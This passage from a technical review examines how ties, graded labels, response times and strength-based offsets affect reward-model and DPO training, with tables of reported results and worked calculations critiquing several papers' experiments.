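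| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the differences were about the size of the variation between runs. On RewardBench, five levels beat binary labels by 4.3 points for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma, well beyond that variation. Most of the gain came from adding a tie as the third level. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

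The simulation probably exaggerates the gain, because its binary labels are unusually noisy. If 65% of people prefer A, a binary label favors B 35% of the time. On the three-level scale, the same pair is a win for A 30% of the time and a tie otherwise. On the five-level scale, it is a slight win for A half the time and a tie otherwise. The graded labels never favor B, whereas real raters who use grades sometimes favor the less popular response. Real raters' binary labels are also likely to be less noisy than the simulated ones. The agreement rates reported earlier imply that a rater picks the less popular response roughly 13% to 25% of the time, if all pairs are equally hard.

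The benefit of graded labels also depended on the loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the winner's score leads by a set margin. RewardBench accuracy was 75.8% with binary labels and 76.6% with five levels. This 0.8-point gain was about a fifth of the gain with the original loss, although the raters, models and pairs were the same. They had tuned the margin only roughly and suspect that this hurt the results.

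### Replacing winners with ties

A separate experiment varied the share of ties. Each training set had 32,768 pairs, so every added tie took the place of a pair with a winner. The last column shows the cross-entropy between Gemma's predictions and the large model's shares, where lower is better:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench | Gemma, cross-entropy |
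|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

A model trained only on ties can minimize the loss by giving every response the same reward. Both models did roughly this, and their cross-entropy was 0.69, the value for predicting 50% on every pair. The few remaining differences in their scores were useless for ranking.

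At the other shares, ties had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points on held-out pairs, and on RewardBench it changed by between -1.2 and +1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points.

Accuracy held up when 75% of the pairs were ties and only 8,192 had a winner. The ties may have made up for the missing winners, or 8,192 winners may already have been enough. Liu, Pan and colleagues expect that dropping the ties would do worse than the run in which every pair had a winner. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on those 8,192 pairs alone, which would test this.

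The change in cross-entropy is much larger. For a pair with a true share of 0.65, a cross-entropy of 6.48 corresponds to a Δ of about 18.5, whereas the correct value is 0.62. With 25% ties, Gemma's predictions were again close to the shares.

This baseline is also unusual, but for the opposite reason. The procedure for drawing three-level labels never produces a win for the response that the large model scored lower. If the set without ties came from those labels, the higher-scored response always wins, and nothing in the data limits the gap between scores. In the earlier experiment, Gemma's binary labels often favored the lower-scored response, and its cross-entropy was 0.57 without any ties. Ties therefore seem to prevent overconfidence mainly when the other labels contain too little disagreement. Filtering out close or disputed pairs, as many developers do, could create the same problem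 in real data.

Llama's cross-entropy also fell, from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 with 25% ties, but the second figure is suspiciously low. For a true share of 0.65, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.65. The Llama models trained on the exact shares reached only 0.57. The team may have measured these runs against different targets.

*Reward Lightning* uses real judgments and a loss based on the Rao-Kupper model (θ = 5), which assigns a probability to ties. Five professional annotators graded videos from 1 to 3 on motion, visual quality and how well they matched the prompt. The developers combined these grades into a weighted total and called a pair a tie if the totals differed by no more than one point. The ties therefore came from grades of individual videos, as in search ranking, rather than from direct comparisons.

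The resulting reward model matched human judgments on 72.2% of pairs in a video benchmark that includes ties, compared with 61.3% for VideoAlign, the strongest earlier model in the comparison. Without the ties, the figures were 86.6% and 73.6%. The tie loss can't explain this lead, because that loss comes from the same paper as VideoAlign. The developers also didn't train a version with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and their printed formula for the full training objective has no term for ties.

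The developers' tests point to another cause for the lead over VideoAlign, a limit on the reward for easy training pairs. Some pairs set a real video against a generated one, and the model could widen the score gap on these easy pairs by learning superficial signs of generated video. The developers stopped rewarding any gap on an easy pair beyond the recent average gap on close pairs. Without this limit, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 62.2%, which would remove nearly all of the lead.

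### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, learns from the order of response times within a group of comparisons. It can also use grades or the level of agreement among raters.

Suppose one rater makes three choices, and faster choices indicate stronger preferences. The method sorts them from fastest to slowest and puts an extra item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. It then treats the list as the result of repeated draws, in which the chance of drawing an item next is proportional to e^Δ. If the rewards put the winners ahead by 2, 1 and 0.5, in the same order as the choices, the probability of the list is

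e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18

The loss is the negative logarithm, 1.70. If the two largest differences are swapped, so that the fastest choice has a Δ of 1 and the next has a Δ of 2, the loss rises to 2.33. The total Bradley-Terry loss is 0.91 in both cases because it does not depend on which choice was faster. The item at 0 makes the model learn the direction of each preference, and a group with only one comparison gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

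Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items with simulated choices and response times. Each training set had only 50 comparisons, divided among five groups that differed in speed. The two noisy simulations produced about 8% wrong choices. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over 100 runs:

| Method | No noise | Noisy choices and times | Drift-diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
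| Bradley-Terry | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all groups combined | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

In these simulations, which produced the label savings mentioned earlier, response times helped when they were informative. Adding them also brought the sizes of the learned reward differences closer to the true ones, raising the correlation between the two from 0.53 to 0.67 without noise, but only from 0.50 to 0.56 under the drift-diffusion model. Misleading times hurt more than informative ones helped. Shuffling the times lowered performance by about nine points compared with ignoring them, and comparing fast raters directly with slow ones lowered it by around six.

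The team then trained reward models on MultiPref and repeated each experiment with 30 random splits of the data. Real response times didn't help. Raters had also given reasons and several other judgments for each pair, so the recorded times may be a poor measure of how hard the choice was. Ranking pairs by how many raters agreed worked better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and it matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving doesn't account for the work of having four people rate each pair.

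The raters' own statements of strength, "slight" or "clear", added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. When a single rater chooses between two grades, many comparisons end up with the same strength, and ResponseRank can only learn from differences in strength. Because NVIDIA averages its raters' grades, a high grade in HelpSteer2 also means that the raters agreed. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues got from weights may therefore come from agreement rather than from how strongly each rater felt.

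ResponseRank may help partly by reducing overfitting. On new MultiPref pairs, even a ResponseRank model trained with random strengths beat a Bradley-Terry model trained for three passes over the data, though this advantage disappeared on RewardBench 2. The method also discards ties, which could have been used as examples of very weak preferences. In small tests on simulated robots and driving, its reward models were generally more accurate and led to somewhat better policies, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

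### Real and simulated grades

The size of the reported gain depends on where the grades came from and on what the researchers used as a binary baseline. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives another unit:

| Experiment | Source of the grades | Binary baseline | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, margins | Real | Same loss without a margin | Small gain, mostly on clear pairs |
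| Wang and colleagues, margins | Real | Plain Bradley-Terry, same pairs | 0 to +0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, weights | Real | Plain Bradley-Terry, same pairs | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, 12 settings | Real | None | Unknown |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, error analysis | Real | Plain Bradley-Terry | 282 errors instead of 433 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, stated strength | Real | Plain Bradley-Terry | +0.6, not significant |
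| Kaufmann and colleagues, rater agreement | Real votes | Plain Bradley-Terry | +3.0 |
| *Reward Lightning*, tie loss | Real item grades | None | Unknown |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues, five levels | Simulated | Winners drawn at random from the simulated shares | +3.5 to +4.3 |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues, 25% to 75% ties | Simulated | Same number of pairs, no ties | −1.2 to +1.7 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, response times | Simulated | Plain Bradley-Terry | +1.4 to +4.4 |

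## Experiments that train policies directly on ties and grades

DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, so researchers can compare the responses that different labels lead to. If a policy trained on ties or grades beats one trained with plain DPO, the reason may be that the labels carry more information, that the new loss helps even with binary labels, or that the loss changes how far the policy moves from the starting model at a given β, which amounts to a different KL penalty. To test these explanations, researchers need to train a policy with the new loss on binary labels and compare policies at equal KL divergence.

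### How a tie pulls toward the starting model

In DPO, Δ is β times the change in the log odds between two responses since training began. If a share p of people prefer A, the ideal policy that Chen and colleagues describe has

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

When p = 0.9, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 9 at β = 1 and by a factor of 81 at β = 0.5. For a true tie, the factor is 1 at every β, so the ideal policy keeps the starting model's ratio.

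Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every Δ is zero and a tie has no gradient. A tie has an effect only after other pairs have changed the ratio. For example, if the wins in the data make the policy favor long translations, the longer of two tied translations becomes more likely, and the tie's gradient counteracts that change. Ties mainly limit changes that make no difference to quality, whereas a higher β limits every change in the policy.

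A tie is a looser constraint than a KL penalty because it fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If those probabilities fall from 2% and 1% to 0.2% and 0.1%, the tie loss stays the same, even though the policy now writes each response a tenth as often. For a small change in the ratio, the strength of the tie's pull relative to the push from wins is proportional to β, so ties have little effect early in training if β is very low.

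### DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Chen and colleagues tested ties on Chinese-English and French-English translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. They had no large dataset with human tie labels, so they constructed the ties. For each sentence, a 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 32 translations, and the automatic measure BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For the summaries, the team first trained a DPO model on all the pairs. They then labeled the pair with the smallest Δ for each post as a tie, which came to about 15% of the pairs.

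Plain DPO has no tie label, so each tie entered its training data as a win for the response that scored slightly higher. Those winners seem to have been arbitrary. When the team reversed all of them in the summary data, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by the reward model PairRM, went from 58.6% to 60.9%.

The table shows each method's best result and the lowest KL at which it reached that result. It leaves out one plain DPO run whose Chinese-English translations were three times too long.

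| Training | Chinese-English, BLEURT | French-English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 at KL 29 | 76.5 at KL 11 | 71.5% at KL 57 |
| Plain DPO, clear pairs and ties | 66.6 at KL 18 | 76.4 at KL 9 | 69.5% at KL 71 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 67.1 at KL 12 | 76.6 at KL 13 | 68.0% at KL 12 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 67.1 at KL 13 | 76.6 at KL 10 | 71.5% at KL 54 |

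Adding ties to plain DPO lowered the best score on all three tasks, though barely in French. The translation scores recovered with the two tie models. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models reach similar quality while staying closer to the starting model. On COMET, a second measure of translation quality, plain DPO scored slightly higher than both tie models in each language.

The same β produces different KLs under different losses. On summaries at β = 0.1, the KL was 27 for plain DPO on clear pairs and 17 once ties were added, but 41 for Rao-Kupper and 54 for Davidson. Both tie models keep pushing winners and losers apart for longer than plain DPO does, and with few ties in the data, this outweighed the ties' pull toward the reference policy.

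At similar KL, the tie models still did better on summaries. Near a KL of 6, plain DPO on clear pairs won 59.0% of comparisons and Rao-Kupper won 65.6%. Near 10, plain DPO won 63.7% and Davidson won 67.2%. With only 256 summaries, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, but the tie models were ahead at both KL levels. The same check isn't possible for Chinese because no plain DPO run on clear pairs had a KL below 29.

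For Rao-Kupper, these results can't separate the labels from the loss. On clear pairs alone, its loss is DPO with a constant offset of log 3, and Chen and colleagues didn't train that version. Davidson's model allows a better test. With ν = 1, its formulas simplify to

P(A wins) = σ(Δ/2)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(Δ/2) × σ(−Δ/2)

This is the same as a rater who makes two independent Bradley-Terry choices at half the reward difference and calls a tie when they conflict. The loss is then, up to a constant, twice the soft-label loss at half the β, with 0.5 as the label for ties. A Davidson run at β = 0.8 therefore differs from a plain DPO run at β = 0.4 on the same pairs almost only in how it labels the ties. (The optimizer largely cancels the factor of two.) Seven sets of runs can be matched this way:

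| Task | β, plain and Davidson | Clear pairs only | Ties with a winner | Ties labeled as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 0.2 and 0.4 | 66.2, KL 68 | 66.6, KL 36 | 67.1, KL 17 |
| Chinese-English | 0.3 and 0.6 | 66.4, KL 63 | 66.6, KL 26 | 66.9, KL 27 |
| Chinese-English | 0.4 and 0.8 | 66.4, KL 56 | 66.6, KL 18 | 67.1, KL 13 |
| Chinese-English | 0.5 and 1.0 | 66.5, KL 51 | 66.4, KL 15 | 67.0, KL 10 |
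| Summaries | 0.025 and 0.05 | 67.9%, KL 97 | 63.7%, KL 88 | 64.8%, KL 82 |
| Summaries | 0.05 and 0.1 | 70.3%, KL 60 | 63.3%, KL 35 | 71.5%, KL 54 |
| Summaries | 0.1 and 0.2 | 62.5%, KL 27 | 57.4%, KL 17 | 66.0%, KL 39 |

In all seven rows, labeling the ties as ties worked better than giving them a winner, so this gain comes from the labels. It is less clear whether including ties is better than leaving them out. In translation, including them raised the score and cut the KL by more than half. But plain DPO on clear pairs also reaches 67.1 with β raised to 1.2, at a KL of 29 instead of 13, so the ties reduced the KL at the best score without improving that score. On summaries, where ties were much rarer, adding them helped in two rows and hurt in the third.

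The pull also appears on new pairs. At β = 0.1, the standard deviation of Δ on held-out Chinese-English ties was 13.2 for plain DPO trained on clear pairs and 1.3 with Rao-Kupper.

### Ties labeled by language models

Liu, Ge and Zhu also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO, with θ = 5, and call the result TDPO. They used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled only 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). So few ties would hardly affect training, so the team mixed them with random samples of the other pairs to make training sets with higher shares of ties, up to 100%.

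Liu, Ge and Zhu trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on each mixture of tied and untied pairs, once with TDPO and once with plain DPO. Qwen judged the responses when Llama had labeled the ties, and Llama judged them when Qwen had. TDPO's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. They take this as evidence that ties improve the learned reward.

The result for ties alone has a simpler explanation. The policy starts with Δ = 0 on every pair, where the tie loss has no gradient, so TDPO leaves the starting model unchanged. The experiment therefore compares the starting model with a model trained by DPO on the winners of near ties. Training on those winners evidently did harm, but dropping the pairs would also have avoided it. The experiments on mixtures lack a control trained with plain DPO on only the untied pairs.

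In a separate experiment, the team kept HH-RLHF's forced choices and added an offset to correct the shrinkage in Δ that choosing at random between tied responses would cause. With a very small model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons against plain DPO with Llama as judge and 53.7% with Qwen. Both win rates exclude comparisons without a clear winner and would be closer to 50% if those counted as half a win. Even with 500 decided comparisons, 53.7% would be within the range of chance.

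The algorithm as printed also seems to correct in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with θ = 5, coin flips on ties shrank a true Δ of 2 to 1.30. The algorithm enlarges the policy's current Δ before putting it into the loss, so the loss is lowest when the enlarged value is 1.30 and the policy's own Δ is 0.78. To recover 2, the loss would have to shrink the policy's Δ.

If the experiments used this version, the gain can't have come from removing the bias. For small Δ, the printed correction has about the same effect on the optimum as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. Liu, Ge and Zhu kept β at 0.1 throughout, so a plain DPO run with a higher β might have done as well.

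### TODO and ties from scores or people

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, trained larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on three-way labels and also used the Rao-Kupper model. They set log θ to 0.5, so that equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores each response, and pairs with equal scores counted as ties. Each training set had 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They also trained models with plain DPO on the same pairs, labeling one response in each tie as the winner.

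The table gives average scores on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before this training, Mistral scored 69.3 and Llama 71.1.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but its largest lead, 4.8 points, came when the training data had no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant offset of 0.5, so the labels can't explain that lead. Adding ties raised TODO's score by at most 0.2 points, and with 30% ties its score on Mistral fell by almost four points. DPO's scores on Mistral also vary from row to row, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the training runs.

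On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 models grade out of 10, Mistral scored 5.96 after training with TODO on pairs that were 20% ties. After training with DPO, it scored 5.55 with the same pairs and 5.94 with an equal number of pairs without ties. For a fixed number of pairs, replacing some wins with ties and using TODO therefore gained almost nothing over DPO without ties on this benchmark.

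Guo and colleagues also used human ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. People called 29.4% of the comparisons in that dataset ties, far more than Llama and Qwen found in HH-RLHF. The next table shows how often Mistral gave the preferred response in a test pair the higher implied reward:

| Training | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
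|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.1 | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.2 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.9% |

With TODO, ties labeled by humans raised accuracy at all three values of θ, while ties based on equal GPT-4 scores lowered it. This may be because equal scores often hide a real preference, as they did in the HelpSteer2 ratings. But all of these changes are under two points, which is about the margin of error for a test set of 1,500 pairs.

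Guo and colleagues don't compare the policies at equal KL. They used a β of only 0.01, at which the pull from ties should be weak until the policy has moved a long way. Runs with larger offsets still show a sign of this pull. With log θ at 0.8 or 1.2, training on UltraFeedback diverged without ties but not with 20% ties.

### Offsets based on preference strength

Three other methods use graded preferences in training the policy, and in most of the experiments the grades came from a model:

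| Method | Grade | Source of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with an offset | Difference between the scores of two responses | Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, people for summaries |
| Soft-label DPO | Estimated probability that one response is better | A language model, PaLM 2-L |
| LiPO | Each response's average chance of beating the others in its list | A reward model trained on human preferences |

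*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from Δ inside the DPO loss, as Llama 2's reward models did with a margin. In the main experiments, the offset is log d, where d is the difference between the two scores, so it is negative when d is below 1. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the gradient has size d/(1 + d), compared with 0.5 for every pair in plain DPO. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 has a gradient of 0.01, while a difference of 2 gives 0.67. The method therefore gives near ties almost no weight and gives clear differences more weight than plain DPO does.

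In their first test, Amini and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive movie reviews, using many values of β. They then looked at the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. Because this comparison accounts for KL, a weaker penalty can't explain the whole gain. However, the classifier that supplied the offsets also scored the reviews.

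When the team multiplied the offset by a factor between 0 and 1, larger factors led to higher rewards and higher KL. With log d as the offset, the policy reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4, while with d itself it needed a KL of about 1. Both versions beat plain DPO overall, so the near-removal of close pairs is only part of the explanation. Comparing them with a constant offset of the same average size would show how much the grades themselves add.

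*TODO* includes a similar comparison. Without ties, its constant offset reached 77.2% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 5.85 on MT Bench, while offsets based on the GPT-4 scores reached 76.8% and 5.95. On this evidence, basing the offset on grades has little advantage over keeping it constant.

The toxicity test gives a rough idea of how many labels an offset could save. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO came close to the offset version. The offset would therefore save labeling time in this setting if grading a pair took less than about a quarter longer than just picking the better response. But more pairs also mean more training steps, and it's hard to see why 1,000 extra labels would make DPO work. Training longer on the same 8,000 pairs might also have closed the gap.

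Only the summarization test used human grades, on a seven-point scale. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons against plain DPO at five levels of randomness in the output. GPT-4 judged the outputs for 100 prompts at each level, and only the 62% is clearly above chance.

### Soft labels in DPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares two ways of using a soft label p in DPO. Conservative DPO uses the ordinary soft-label loss. Geometric DPO, the paper's own method, multiplies Δ by 2p − 1:

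loss = −log σ((2p − 1)Δ)

When two responses are tied (p = 0.5), the geometric DPO loss is constant, so the pair has no effect on training. Conservative DPO instead pulls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities back to its value in the starting model. The paper reports that geometric DPO produced better responses than training on binary labels, especially on datasets where most labels expressed only moderate confidence. Conservative DPO did poorly on those datasets.

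An artificial problem with 100 possible actions illustrates the paper's explanation. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy gave the highest probability to a low-reward action because that action was common in the training data. Plain and geometric DPO moved the policy to actions with high rewards.

This may be due more to the KL penalty than to the labels. The example computes the policy with β = 1. Plain DPO shifts the policy toward the best actions by exaggerating the rewards, but a lower β would also do this with accurate rewards. The language experiments changed the penalty too, since geometric DPO used a larger β than plain DPO.

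Geometric DPO also depends on stopping early. A pair with p = 0.95 needs a Δ of 2.5 to bring its loss down to 0.1, while a pair with p = 0.55 needs 22.5. Early in training, the pair with the clearer preference has the larger gradient, so its Δ grows faster. If training continued until the losses were equal, the policy would separate the nearly equal responses the most.

### Ranking lists of responses with LambdaRank weights

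In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied LambdaRank's weights, which come from search ranking, to policy training. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair. A response's grade is its average chance of winning these comparisons, between 0 and 1. LiPO computes the DPO loss for every pair and weights it by the two responses' differences in grade and in position in the list.

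If three responses have grades of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the gain difference in LiPO between the best and the worst is about 50 times as large as for grades of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plain DPO treats both lists the same. LiPO gives no weight to a pair of responses with equal grades, so it ignores ties, as LambdaRank does.

All the methods trained on the same lists, which makes the comparison with DPO unusually clean. The table shows how often the responses beat a reference answer, according to a separate language model:

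| Policy and task | DPO | LiPO |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters, summaries | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 770 million parameters, dialogue | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| 11 billion parameters, summaries | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| 11 billion parameters, dialogue | 68.8% | 69.8% |

Human raters favored LiPO more strongly. Choosing among summaries from three methods, they preferred LiPO's 40% of the time and DPO's 19%. In dialogue, the figures were 27% and 20%.

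With constant weights, LiPO becomes DPO on all the pairs. Removing either the grades or the positions from the weights made results worse. But the grades come from a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, and they add no human judgments about the strength of those preferences. The gain therefore comes from using existing labels more fully, and the experiments don't show whether collecting graded labels from people would help. Liu, Qin and colleagues used a single β of 0.05 and didn't compare the methods at equal KL, so LiPO might also have moved the policy further from the reference model.

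One experiment used human rankings without a reward model, with 2,600 prompts and three ranked responses per prompt. LiPO won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answer, and DPO won 25.5%. The evaluation used 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three prompts.

Training the policy to match each response's grade directly, with a squared error, produced win rates of only 39.9% on summaries and 22.0% in dialogue. DPO defines a response's score by the change in its probability, so a score of 0.5 at β = 0.05 would require the policy to make that response about 22,000 times as likely, which it can't do for most of the responses in a list. Grades therefore have to be turned into comparisons between responses to train a policy, although a reward model can be trained to match them directly.

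### Large gaps and good responses

Developers who keep only strong preferences for DPO also change which responses the policy learns from, because a response that wins by a large margin is usually a very good one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and much less on the quality of the rejected one. Larger gaps between responses helped mostly because they came with better preferred responses.

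*AIR* (2025) separates the effect of the preferred response's score from the effect of the score gap within a pair. It compares pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 with pairs where it scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of gaps similar. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better than training on the low-scoring pairs, averaged across several benchmarks, and 17.1 points better on one of them, Arena-Hard.

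A comparison label doesn't show how good either response is on its own. A pair with scores of 9 and 7 and a pair with scores of 3 and 1 could both be labeled "better", and an offset or weight based on that label would be the same for both. Grades for each response would let a developer select the first pair and skip the second. The developer could also generate better responses, which would raise the quality of the preferred ones without a new kind of label.

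## Using ties to weaken reliance on misleading features

Spurious features correlate with quality in the training data but don't make a response good, such as length when the winning responses tend to be longer. In DPO, a tie between two equally good responses counteracts changes that other pairs have made to the odds between them, so ties could reduce a policy's reliance on such features.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out when using ties weakens reliance on misleading features. They also argue that more ordinary data doesn't solve the problem, even if every label is correct.

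### How spurious features get weight

The analysis covers policies and reward models in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Causal features make a response good, and raters judge only by these. Spurious features correlate with the causal ones. Moya and colleagues also assume that training changes the weights so little that Δ stays well below 1 for nearly all pairs.

Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. Let q be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and l the same difference in length. Then

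Δ = a·q + b·l

where a and b are the learned weights (for DPO, they already include β). On each pair, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes b in proportion to l × σ(−Δ), and for small Δ, σ(−Δ) is close to ½ − Δ/4. Training settles where the average push on both weights is zero:

a × mean(q²) + b × mean(q·l) = 2 × mean(q)

a × mean(q·l) + b × mean(l²) = 2 × mean(l)

If both features are scaled so that their mean squares are 1, and r stands for mean(q·l), the weight on length is

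b = 2 × [mean(l) − r × mean(q)] / (1 − r²)

The formula contains the two causes that Moya and colleagues identify, a mean difference (winners are longer on average) and a correlation between length and quality across pairs. It doesn't include the number of pairs, so more data from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same b.

The table gives the weights for four invented datasets, all with a mean(q) of 0.3:

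| Dataset | mean(l) | r | Weight on quality, a | Weight on length, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correlation only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Raters judge quality, model reads it exactly | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Raters judge quality, model reads it with noise | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the correlation makes the model penalize length, so the two causes can work against each other. Moya and colleagues prove that the model gives spurious features some weight unless the two effects cancel exactly, and they treat exact cancellation as a coincidence.

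The third row is an important exception. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only quality, and the model can measure quality exactly, then mean(l) is always r × mean(q), and b is zero. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the raters' true weights, including their zero weight on length, so correct labels alone don't produce the problem.

In the fourth row, which is more realistic, half of the variation in the model's reading of quality is noise. Length then carries information about quality that the model can't get elsewhere, so using it improves predictions on the training data. In the experiments with a small neural network, the causal features were likewise noisy measurements of quality, while one spurious feature had much less noise.

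Even in the third row, training initially raises the weight on length because winners are longer on average. The first step moves b half as far as a, and only later steps undo this. In one of the paper's simulations, Bradley-Terry raters judged only the causal features. The spurious weights overshot and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the value the formula predicted. Developers often make only one pass over preference data, so some of this early weight may remain when training ends.

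Weight on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature keeps predicting quality. If the features in the fourth row are normally distributed, the model picks the better response in 80% of new pairs. If longer responses become worse by as much as they used to be better, its accuracy drops to 50%.

### Tie training step by step

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data:

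1. Collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features.
2. Pick the winner of each pair at random, or enter the pair twice, once in each order.
3. Mix these pairs with the strict pairs, meaning those with a real winner, and train with the usual loss.

For a tie between a long and a short response of equal quality, q is 0 and Δ is b·l. The weight on quality doesn't appear in Δ, so the tie can't change it directly. Suppose b is 0.4 and the length difference is 2, which puts the longer response ahead by 0.8. If the longer response is labeled the winner, the loss is 0.37 and training raises b in proportion to 2 × σ(−0.8) = 0.62. If the shorter response is labeled the winner, the loss is 1.17 and training lowers b in proportion to 2 × σ(0.8) = 1.38. Because the loss is convex, the change is larger when the label contradicts the model, so b falls when averaged over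 the two labels. At b = 0 the two changes cancel, and the ties stop changing b.

The strict pairs still favor length, so b settles between its old value and zero. With one spurious feature, the same small-Δ approximation gives

new b / old b = αD / (αD + (1 − α)T)

where α is the share of strict pairs, T is the mean squared length difference in the ties, and D is 1 − r². In the fourth dataset, suppose 30% of the pairs are ties and T is 5, so that the tied responses differ in length much more than ordinary pairs do. The weight on length falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The weight on quality rises from 0.40 to 0.55, because the strict pairs now have to rely on quality to explain the winners. Accuracy drops from 80% to 77% on pairs like the training data and rises from 50% to 71% when the correlation reverses. There is a small cost because length really was informative in training.

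Picking the winner of a tie at random has the same average effect as a soft label of 0.5, as shown earlier, so the loss is not new. Tie training adds a reason to look for ties between responses that differ greatly in irrelevant features. Ties between near-identical responses help little because T in the formula is then close to zero. With several spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition on how the ties interact with the existing correlations, and it guarantees a reduction in the features' combined effect but not in every weight.

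### Results for small networks and hotel choices

In linear simulations with five causal and five spurious features, the reduction closely matched the theory. Moya and colleagues then trained a small neural network on features that a second, fixed network had mixed together, so that no input was purely causal or purely spurious. When they reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, a network trained only on strict pairs was right about 25% of the time, well below chance, so it relied mostly on the spurious features. Its accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, although the ties had little effect in the smallest training sets.

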